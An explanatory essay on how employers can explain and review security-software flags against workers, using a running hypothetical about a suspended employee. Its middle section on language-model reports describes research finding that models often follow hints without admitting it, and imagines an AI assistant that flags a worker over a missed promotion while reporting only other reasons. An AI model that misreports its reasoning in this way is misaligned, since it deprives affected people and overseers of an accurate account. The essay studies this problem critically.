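Suppose that Ines's manager goes on leave the morning after the download and doesn't answer the phone. Peter can't confirm that she had permission to take the files, so he suspends her on full pay for three days. The firm might send her this letter:

> Our security systems have detected activity on your account that violates company policy. We have suspended your access with immediate effect. For security reasons, we cannot provide further details. This decision is final.
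>
> Corporate Security

Ines doesn't know which activity the firm means, so she can't mention the phone call. She might guess that it concerns the archive, or spend the evening worrying about a private email she sent in January. She also doesn't know who decided or whether anyone looked at her case. The letter would reveal nothing to a thief, but it also leaves an innocent person uninformed.

Peter could instead write:

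> At 1:40 on 3 March, someone using your account downloaded about 4,000 files from the project archive, far more than you usually download. Our monitoring software flagged this. It has no record of phone calls or conversations, and most of its flags turn out to have an innocent explanation.
>
> I checked the file logs and looked for a written request for the copy, but found none. I have not been able to reach your manager, who is on leave. Because the archive contains confidential designs, I have suspended your access until 17:00 on 6 March, on full pay. I have not concluded that you did anything wrong.
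>
> Please tell me if anyone asked you to copy the files, even by phone, where the copy is now, and whether someone else could have used your account. You can ring me today and bring a colleague or union representative to any meeting.
>
> If you disagree with my decision, Maria in the legal department can reverse it. She has not been involved so far. I have left out the software's exact settings because they could help someone avoid detection, but Maria can see them.
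>
> Peter, Security

Ines can now reply that her manager rang her the evening before about the move to a new server. Peter can look up the call in the company's phone records, ask the server team about the move, and check that the copy is still on her work computer. He may be able to restore her access the same afternoon, without waiting for the manager.

The letter describes the software's role and the main elements of the decision, which is what Article 86 would require. It omits the threshold, Ines's normal number of downloads, and any other signals that contributed to the score. But if one of those signals had been important to Peter's decision, he would have to describe it at least in general terms so that Ines could answer the actual accusation.

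If a colleague had reported her, Peter could leave out the colleague's name, and perhaps the report itself, as long as the download alone justified the suspension. If it didn't, he would have to find other evidence or let her keep working.

The second letter takes Peter perhaps twenty minutes longer to write, which the firm can easily spare when there are only two flags a week. If he had 200 alarms to clear in a shift, he could not write it even with a template, because he would not have checked any logs or looked for a request. He could truthfully add only one thing to the first letter, that the score was high.

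## Can an operator say truthfully why the system flagged someone?

Peter wrote to Ines that the software had flagged an unusually large download, which he took from the alert on his screen. If her score had risen because of the time of day or a poor performance review instead, she would have prepared an answer to the wrong point. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what produced the flag. Whether Peter can give a faithful explanation depends largely on the kind of software his firm has bought.

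### Explaining a flag doesn't justify a suspension

Suppose Peter knows exactly how the tool works and tells Ines that it flagged her because she logged in at night and downloaded a lot of files. This explanation could be complete and faithful, but it gives no reason to suspend her, because people may work at night and her job involves downloading files.

An early draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), the British guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, treats a system's output as one of several things a person considers before deciding. It adds that people should still be able to hold someone accountable when an AI system has helped with the decision.

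The firm could also justify dismissing Ines if Peter found that she had offered the archive to a competitor, even if nobody knew why the tool had flagged her. Her colleagues would still want to know why, because a tool that adds points for night work will keep flagging people who work at night.

### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a points system that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. A machine-learning algorithm chose its five items and their points. For instance, two or more earlier arrests add a point, and being at least 40 on release subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 3 means 88.1%. Anyone can check the total and see which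 items produced it.

A list of rules works much the same way. Ines's firm might flag anyone who downloads ten times their normal volume after midnight or emails confidential files to a private address. Rudin points out that with such a list, a company only has to show someone the rule that applied to them. If the first rule flagged Ines, Peter could show her that rule and keep the other secret.

The *explainable boosting machine* is more flexible. It learns a separate curve for each factor and can add terms for pairs of factors:

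score = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …

Here *x*₁ might be the number of files and *x*₂ the hour. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) applies such a model to card fraud. A reviewer can't remember dozens of curves, but can look up how much each input added to one person's score.

Reviewers can also see what a readable model leaves out. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. The score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If Peter had a list of his tool's inputs, he would notice that none records whether a worker had permission.

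Even a simple model can't be interpreted if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could probably interpret COMPAS if its owner published it. A firm buying security software should therefore ask whether its own reviewers will be allowed to see the model.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Many models are too complicated to read, so a second program estimates how much each factor contributed to the score. A popular method uses *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the factors are the players and the score is the payoff.

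The method adds the factors one at a time, notes how much the score rises with each, and averages the rises over every possible order. With *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is the sum, over every group *S* of the other factors, of

[|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

In this formula, |*S*| is the number of factors in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the tool is given only those factors. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. The second is how much *i* then adds to the score.

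Suppose Ines's tool gives a score of 10 when there is no night login or large download, 20 for a night login alone, 30 for a large download alone, and 80 for both. It flags any score above 45.

| Order | Night login adds | Large download adds |
|---|---|---|
| Night login first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| Large download first | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 40 |

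The shares add up to 70, the rise from 10 to 80. But if Peter told Ines that the download contributed 40 points, she would probably conclude that the download alone would have raised her score from 10 to 50, enough for a flag. It would have raised it only to 30. The download alone adds 20 points, the other factor alone adds 10, and the remaining 40 appear only when the two occur together. The method splits those 40 equally between the two factors, so the shares don't show that most of the rise came from the combination.

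A different tool might give 40 for the night login alone, 50 for the download alone and 80 for both. It would produce the same shares of 30 and 40, but it would flag a large download at noon, and Ines's tool would not. So Ines can't work out from the shares whether she can safely finish the job the next day. An explainable boosting machine could show the 40 points for the combination as a separate term.

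*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the shares also depend on what counts as a factor. Suppose the tool also records the download's size in megabytes, which always rises in step with the number of files. In the version of the method that accounts for correlations, the night login's share rises from 30 to about 37, while the number of files and the megabytes get about 17 each. The night login now looks like the main cause, although Ines's actions and score are unchanged.

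Another version ignores the correlations, so the model has to score impossible cases, such as 4,000 files with a total size of almost nothing. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments in which models discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the odd cases used to generate the explanations, so the explanations looked fair. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that even exact Shapley values can give weight to a factor that is irrelevant to the output and none to one that is relevant.

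Explanation programs often only estimate how important each factor was. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested how accurate such estimates are. They trained an explainable boosting machine to recognise survey respondents who had had a heart attack. They could read the true importance of each factor from this model and compare it with the programs' estimates. They measured agreement between the rankings of factors on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

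KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME, which fits a simple substitute model, stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and only about six of its top ten factors belonged there. These rankings describe the model as a whole, so they don't show how often an explanation for one person would be wrong, but they suggest that Peter should ask which program produced the bar chart next to an alert and what settings it used.

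Even perfect shares would be the same whether or not Ines's manager had phoned her, because they divide up the score, and the score does not take into account whether she was authorised to download the files.

### What would have prevented the flag

Kumar and colleagues draw on social science research that found people usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*. A *counterfactual explanation* addresses this question by describing a change that would have led to a different output. Peter could write, "Without the large download, the software would not have flagged you," or, "If you had downloaded the files during the day, the software would not have flagged you." Both statements are true, since her score would have been 20 in the first case and 30 in the second.

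Both sentences are faithful, but each leaves out something Ines needs to know. If Peter mentions only the download, she will defend what she took, and if he mentions only the hour, she may think she is in trouble for working late. Rudin describes a similar problem in lending, where an applicant might qualify by cutting debt and saving more, or by finding a better-paid job. The lender can't easily tell which the applicant would find easier, so it doesn't know which to suggest.

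With two factors, Peter can avoid choosing by giving all four scores. With 20 factors that are each present or absent, there would be more than a million scores, so he would do better to give several counterfactuals and tell Ines that there are others.

Counterfactuals also show the difference between the flag and the decision. "If your manager had asked you in writing, the software would not have flagged you" is false, because the tool doesn't look for requests. "If your manager had asked you in writing, I would not have suspended you" may well be true, but Peter can't get it from the tool.

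### Reports written by a language model

Peter's AI assistant might summarise the alert like this: "The user's activity is consistent with data theft. The volume is ten times her baseline, the hour is unusual, and the archive contains confidential designs." If a separate program calculated the score and didn't give the language model its reasons, this explanation of why the score was high is a guess, even though it reads like a careful colleague's reasoning.

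A language model may also make its own judgement, for example by marking the alert as urgent. Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning matches what led to its answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

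*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and others tested in 2025 whether models acknowledge the hints they follow, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs in all. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people, the average was 53.9%.

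Young also searched the models' working notes and final answers separately for keywords. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the notes but only about 28.6% of the answers. If Peter sees only the assistant's final report, he may miss something the assistant acknowledged only in its notes.

The percentages are uncertain. In earlier work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint that had no effect, such as when it compares a finished answer with the hint. The tests also used exam questions rather than security alerts, and many products now use newer models than the ones tested.

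The objection about unmentioned hints is fair, since no useful explanation lists every influence. But the omission matters a great deal to Ines if she would dispute the missing influence. Suppose the assistant sees that she was recently passed over for promotion, marks the alert as urgent for that reason, and then mentions only the files in its report. Every sentence in the report could be true, and she would still have no chance to dispute the use of the missed promotion against her.

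A model's written reasoning for a routine alert may not show why it flagged someone. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, and sorting an alert may be too easy to require it. That paper and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also cite findings that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing.

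Asking the assistant whether the promotion influenced it won't establish whether it did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question even though they had evidently used one. The firm would learn more by repeating the researchers' experiment. It could remove the promotion from the file, run the alert again several times, and see whether the assistant still marks the alert as urgent.

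Peter can use a well-written report as a list of things to check in the logs, such as the number of files, the time and the contents of the archive. But he shouldn't copy the words "flagged because" into a letter to Ines just because the report sounds sensible.

### Are readable models less accurate?

Rudin's answer to all these problems is to use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. Rudin argues that an explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

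A substitute model can also match the original model's output while using different factors. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could imitate it fairly well using race, and a defendant could then be told that the prediction was made because they are black, although the original model never used race.

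This argument is strongest against programs like LIME, which build a substitute model. The four scores in Ines's case come from the tool itself, so they are faithful but incomplete. With an opaque model, Peter can't easily tell what else would have changed the score.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful factors. That belief is behind the usual objection to them, that a firm using one would catch fewer thieves or flag more innocent people. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suspects that this is common, because data often allow many different models of similar accuracy, and when there are many, at least one is probably readable. A firm therefore has reason to look for a readable model,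 but it may not find one.

In recent tests, some readable models scored almost as well as the best alternative, while others did much worse. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on 442,067 people. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 0.843, and the best of the others scored 0.844. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.782 on one dataset, against 0.815 for the best opaque model. On another dataset it scored only 0.476, against 0.942, though a decision tree, which is also readable, reached 0.844. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found no consistent winner among readable methods for sorting cases into two groups. Ines's employer would therefore have to test several readable models on its own data.

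The newest opaque models outperform interpretable ones by a wider margin than older opaque models did. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a ranking of 99 methods on *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables. On the benchmark's 38 classification datasets, the explainable boosting machine, which is interpretable, won 48% of its comparisons with other methods. XGBoost, an older opaque method, won 55%, and the leading model, LimiX-2, won 94%.

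TabICL and TabPFN v2, the most advanced opaque models that Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested, had win rates of 60% and 46%. The study's finding that readability did not measurably reduce performance may therefore not hold against the current leaders. But a win rate counts a tiny advantage the same as a large one, so it doesn't show how many more thieves LimiX-2 would catch.

Some models are a compromise between the two types. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts an opaque model to show how much weight each past case had in a prediction. Its best version was right 82.9% of the time on 55 datasets, compared with 83.3% for the strongest version of the original model. With a model like this, Peter could tell Ines which earlier downloads hers resembled, but not necessarily why the model rated them as similar.

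The effect of lower accuracy depends on what the firm does with a flag. If a readable tool caught as many thieves but raised the false flag rate from 1% to 1.2%, it would flag about 20 more innocent people a year at Ines's firm. That would mean about 20 more wrongful suspensions if the firm suspended everyone it flagged, or one more investigation every two or three weeks if it investigated first. Peter might make up the time spent on those investigations because he could see what to check. A platform with 200 flags a night might get nearly 40 more with the readable tool, and could reasonably prefer the opaque one as long as people still investigated before closing accounts.

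Rudin also doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people gaming a score, since a well-designed score should improve only when the person does. That may work for credit, but a thief could improve a security score by splitting a download into small parts and still steal the same data. Still, a firm can keep a readable model secret from its workforce, so the risk of evasion is a poor reason to buy a tool that nobody at the firm can read.

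Rudin proposes requiring companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Ines's employer should ask for that comparison before buying a tool. If the difference in accuracy is small, it should choose the readable tool, because Peter could then explain the flags.

### What Peter can truthfully say

If the tool is opaque, Peter usually can't fully explain to Ines why it flagged her. He can still tell her quite a lot if he has evidence for each statement.

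| What Peter can say | What he needs |
|---|---|
| "The software used file logs, login times and personnel records, but no phone records." | The provider's list of inputs |
| "Your score was above the level at which the software raises a flag." | The score and threshold from that night |
| "Last year, about one flag in twelve turned out to be right." | The firm's own results from investigating flags |
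| "I searched the file logs myself and found no written request." | A record of what he searched |
| "With a download of your usual size, the software would not have flagged you." | A new run on the same version of the software |

The error rate needs the most care because an average can hide large differences between groups. At the threshold Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, their readable model detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The false alarm rate also differed between the sexes, by about 14 percentage points. XGBoost had almost the same gaps, so a readable model isn't automatically fair. But the readable model let the researchers see how sex affected its predictions and edit it to shrink the gaps.

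Ideally, Peter would tell Ines how often the tool is wrong about people who work at night. With about 109 flags a year, the firm may have too few cases to know. If nobody has counted, he should write that the firm doesn't know how often its flags are right. The head of security may not like that sentence, but it is true, and Ines can show it to the appeal panel.

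## How well do reviewers catch the system's errors?

If Peter had recognised that the flag on Ines was wrong, he wouldn't have needed to write to her. Researchers have tested how often people notice such errors in tasks using risk scores for defendants, medical images, photographs of faces and suspicious emails. None of these tasks involves ringing a manager, so the results give only a rough idea of how well Peter would do.

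*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a system's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Peter would commit the first kind if he suspended Ines over a false flag. He would commit the second if he overlooked a thief because the tool hadn't flagged them, in which case the firm might lose its data but no innocent person would lose their job.

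### Following wrong advice

In 2019, Green and Chen asked people to predict reoffending, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, people who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they lost accuracy by departing from it. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

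Later studies found that people both follow bad advice and ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample and then saw an AI system's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure made the experts' errors larger but didn't make them abandon correct answers more often.

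Those 38 switches are about 7% of all 560 assessments, but that total includes cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong in a quarter of the assessments, for example, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 38 of 140 cases, or 27%. How often experts are misled when the AI is wrong matters more to Ines, because about 92% of her employer's flags are wrong.

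The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it required extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In the version of Peter's job with an "approve" button, the form he has to fill in to reject a flag adds this kind of effort.

### People and AI together

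Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

AI agents found and read the papers for this analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the same three researchers had found much the same pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in those earlier experiments, a human and an AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better at the task, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone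 when the AI was better.

If Peter looked only at the logs the tool had already scored, he might therefore make its decisions worse. He can improve on them by finding out things the tool can't, such as what Ines's manager said on the phone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that the studies may have differed in other ways.

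Extra information doesn't help everyone, however. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 American judges, some of whom predicted defendants' behaviour better than an algorithm did. These judges seemed to make good use of details in the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of their behaviour. Peter might similarly read too much into a rumour that Ines was unhappy at work.

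People with a tool can outperform people without one. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with 4,681 cases in child protection, where teams decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult an algorithm alongside their usual information. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital stays for injuries, although the teams investigated no more cases overall. This result is a good reason to give people such tools, but the experiment only compared decisions made with the algorithm to decisions made without it, so it doesn't show how often the teams caught the algorithm's mistakes.

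### Matching faces

Face recognition is one of the few security tasks for which researchers have directly measured how well people catch false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 untrained volunteers whether pairs of good-quality photographs showed the same person. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs. Nine were false matches, meaning one of four commercial algorithms had scored two different people as similar enough to match. The other three showed the same person.

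The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would get through only at a loose setting, and 21% of those that would get through even at a strict one, because a stricter setting removes the obvious mistakes and leaves pairs of people who look very much alike. Results at the strict setting also varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, although these were about equally accurate on their own. Edakoth and colleagues' figures show that the share of errors reviewers missed more than doubled and their detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%, although the paper mistakenly says at one point that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

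A strict setting is still much safer for innocent people. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. A setting that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let 85 through. A stricter setting that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21% of them let about two through. So a firm should choose the strict setting, but it shouldn't expect its reviewers to catch as large a share of the remaining errors.

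The volunteers were worse at recognising a true match. When both photographs showed the same person, only 67% of their answers were correct. Uber Eats removed the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang over supposed mismatches between selfies, and a reviewer checking such a case has to recognise that two different-looking pictures show the same person. The 67% figure may be too low, because most of the pairs showed different people and the volunteers may have come to expect that. But the photographs were also better than most selfies, which may have made the task easier.

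Accuracy depends heavily on picture quality. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites a test in which 300 untrained people scored 89.9% on sharp, front-facing photographs. In another test, 60 untrained people scored 66% on photographs with varied lighting, poses and expressions, where guessing would give 50%. A selfie that a courier takes in the rain is closer to the photographs in the second test.

Edakoth and colleagues didn't tell the volunteers what the software had decided, but a reviewer at work usually knows. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) describes experiments by Fysh and Bindemann in which an on-screen label gave the supposed answer. People became more accurate when the label was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

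Professionals also have trouble catching the system's errors. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners searched lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates chosen by software. With longer lists, they picked the wrong person more often and found the right one less often. A guard is therefore more likely to accuse an innocent customer if a shop's system offers 50 possible shoplifters than if it offers 10.

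### Alarms that are mostly false

Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, spend much of their time on false alarms. *99% False Positives*, cited in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), is a 2022 study of analysts' perspectives by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, so the number in its title isn't a measured error rate for the whole industry.

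*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how an AI agent's verdicts affect analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 outside analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short justification, while a control group saw only the emails. The agent made no mistakes on the emails chosen, so Bono gave a few of them a wrong verdict and a plausible false justification.

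| The agent's wrong verdict | Analysts who got it wrong after seeing the verdict | Analysts who got it wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", for a malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", for a harmless email | 54% | 48% |

The false reassurance clearly misled analysts. The false accusation made less difference, and Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. Analysts also spent longer on malicious emails when they had the agent's help. But each analyst saw only one harmless email with a false accusation, so the comparison is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the false accusation could have changed the error rate by anything from a 13 percentage point decrease to a 25 point increase.

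About half the analysts got the harmless email wrong either way, which is the bigger problem for someone in Ines's position. The control group, which saw no AI verdicts, called 35% of the other harmless emails malicious. The agent's correct verdicts reduced this to 14%, so on the whole the AI reduced false alarms. The pay scheme probably made analysts more suspicious, since they got four points for catching a malicious email and only one for recognising a harmless one. Bono chose those values because a missed attack usually costs a company much more than a false alarm.

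That reasoning works for an email, which nobody minds losing, but not for a person. Missing a thief harms the firm, while wrongly suspending Ines harms her. If the firm bases bonuses only on its own losses, Peter will learn to suspend people when in doubt.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations about language models in security work. Most argued that the models should lean towards raising false alarms, and one explained that humans could then make the final check. But the interviewees also rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks they discussed, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. A manager said that people see that the tool works, and at some point "they skip the review, because it's easier". These are opinions rather than measurements, but they show that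 the same teams count on a human check and expect people to stop doing it.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on such systems for a long time may also lose the skill to check them. Much of their evidence on generative AI comes from writing and programming, and some of it is users' descriptions of their own experience, so it's not yet clear how quickly a security analyst would lose that skill.

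They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals, so a tired reviewer who approves too much can reinforce bad outputs. If Peter confirmed flags at Ines's firm without checking them and the tool was trained on his answers, it would learn to flag people who download files at night as thieves. The firm's statistics would also be wrong, because every false flag he confirmed would count as a success.

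### When officials overrule the system

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have data only on the share of cases in which staff departed from a system's recommendation. That share varies widely.

- Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officers accepted its score about 95% of the time, although their training told them to overrule it if the evidence justified that. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the same figure and traces it to a study from 2014.
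- In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks overrode it in just under one case in 100.
- American judges in a randomised trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine*. Their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen the recommendations.

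The Home Office describes only the procedure for reviewing its software's recommendations in British immigration enforcement. In a document from the ICO, the data protection regulator, the Home Office says staff accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. The lack of targets removes one reason to agree with the software, but it doesn't show how often staff disagree.

A low override rate could mean that the system is usually right or that the staff are passive. Evidence from Poland suggests passivity, since clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors. The Spanish figure is harder to interpret. The New York Times found that dozens of women whom VioGén had rated at low or no risk were later murdered, but with more than 100,000 active cases, even a good system with attentive officers would sometimes be wrong. To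 judge the officers, one would need to know how often they accepted a score despite having evidence that contradicted it. Eticas mentions research suggesting that officers question the score less when they have more work, which would suggest passivity.

A high override rate doesn't prove good reviewing either. If Peter tossed a coin for each of the year's 109 flags, he would reject about half of them and look independent, but he would be as likely to clear a thief as an innocent person. Overrides can also be unfair. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes how judges in Kentucky overrode a low-risk score more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

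A change in how often people disagree with a system is also ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a fall in disagreement, which may mean that people have stopped thinking about the system's output. But disagreement would also fall if the system improved. In one American study of sentencing, a tool's influence on judges weakened over the years. *Man and machine* cites this among its reasons for finding no sign that judges rely on such tools too much. The study is good evidence against the idea that everyone eventually defers to the system. But judges are used to defending their own decisions, and they usually hear from the defendant's side. Peter, with 200 alarms to clear in a shift, has more in common with the Polish clerks.

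Interpreting an override rate requires finding out whether the reviewer or the system was right, which is difficult because a decision often makes its own errors harder to detect. A court can't observe whether someone it jailed would have committed a crime if released. Once Ines's firm has dismissed her, nobody has much reason to keep looking for evidence that she was innocent. And if Peter wrongly clears a thief, the firm may never notice the theft. To detect these errors, the firm would have to reinvestigate a sample of both dismissals and clearances, or give Peter some cases to which it already knew the answer.

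### Do explanations help reviewers?

Evidence is mixed on whether Peter would find the tool's mistakes more easily if he could see why it had flagged Ines. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations didn't reliably improve a team's results when the person and the AI were about equally accurate.

More recently, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI systems that gave explanations than from systems that didn't. But they measured the gain over people working alone. If a system is usually right, explanations can increase that gain by leading people to agree with the system more often, even when it is wrong. So the explanations could have improved people's overall performance while making them worse at catching errors.

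Explanations in security tools may well have this effect. The analysts in Bono's trial saw a justification with each verdict, and invented justifications helped make the wrong verdicts believable, though the trial can't separate their effect from that of the verdict itself. Some people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted reasons and sources so they could check a model's output. Others pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

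The type of explanation also seems to matter. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 students to sort simulated alerts with four types of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| A bar showing how confident the AI was | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
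| What would have changed the result | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

People read the sentences quickly, and some beginners accepted them uncritically. The statements about what would have changed the result took more time and effort but led to better decisions. The study was small, with four alerts per person for each type of explanation, and Rajhans works for a company that sells security software. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that any of the four types was better than no explanation.

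*Trusting the Tool* summarises research that helps explain these conflicting results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. For example, an explanation that cites line 40 of a log lets a reviewer check that line instead of reading the whole log.

If the tool reports that Ines downloaded 4,000 files at 1:40, Peter can confirm it in a minute. But that checks only whether the tool counted correctly, and it may make him more confident that she is a thief. He needs an explanation that helps him check whether she had permission. For instance, the alert could state that the tool has no record of phone calls and that the archive was due to move that week, so he would know whom to ring. Rajhans similarly recommends that tools point out their own blind spots.

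Having people decide before they see the AI's output also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Some over-reliance remains, since the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems that make them think first, so a firm that lets its analysts choose their own tools may end up with the ones that mislead them most. The extra effort is worthwhile for a dismissal, which Peter rarely has to consider, but it probably isn't practical for 200 alarms in a shift.

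### Innocent people who remain after review

None of these studies gives a number for how many false flags Peter would catch, but it is possible to calculate what different numbers would mean. In a year, the tool flags nine thieves and about 100 innocent people. If Peter upholds a share *k* of the correct flags and clears a share *c* of the false ones, and the firm sanctions everyone whose flag he upholds, then

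share of sanctioned people who are guilty = 9*k* / (9*k* + 100 × (1 − *c*)).

| Peter's review | Thieves sanctioned | Innocent people sanctioned | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Tosses a coin | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |
| Keeps all thieves, clears half of the innocent | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Keeps all thieves, clears nine in ten of the innocent | 9 | 10 | 47% |
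| Keeps all thieves, clears 99 in 100 of the innocent | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The coin saves 50 innocent people by luck but doesn't improve the share at all. A reviewer who clears nine in ten saves 90 innocent people's jobs, but only 47% of the people the firm still sanctions are guilty. Few employers would dismiss someone if they knew the chance of guilt was that low, but a firm that trusted its careful reviewer might do so without working out the figure.

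The experiments suggest that nine in ten is optimistic for a quick check. Bono's analysts cleared only 46% of the harmless emails that the agent had wrongly called malicious. If Peter did no better, he would uphold the flags on about 54 innocent people, and at most 14% of those sanctioned would be guilty. The volunteers who compared faces at the strict setting rejected 79% of false matches but accepted only 67% of true ones. At those rates, Peter would uphold the flags on about six thieves and 21 innocent people, so 22% of those sanctioned would be guilty. If he has time to investigate, he should do better than either group because he can question the people involved, but nobody has shown how much better.

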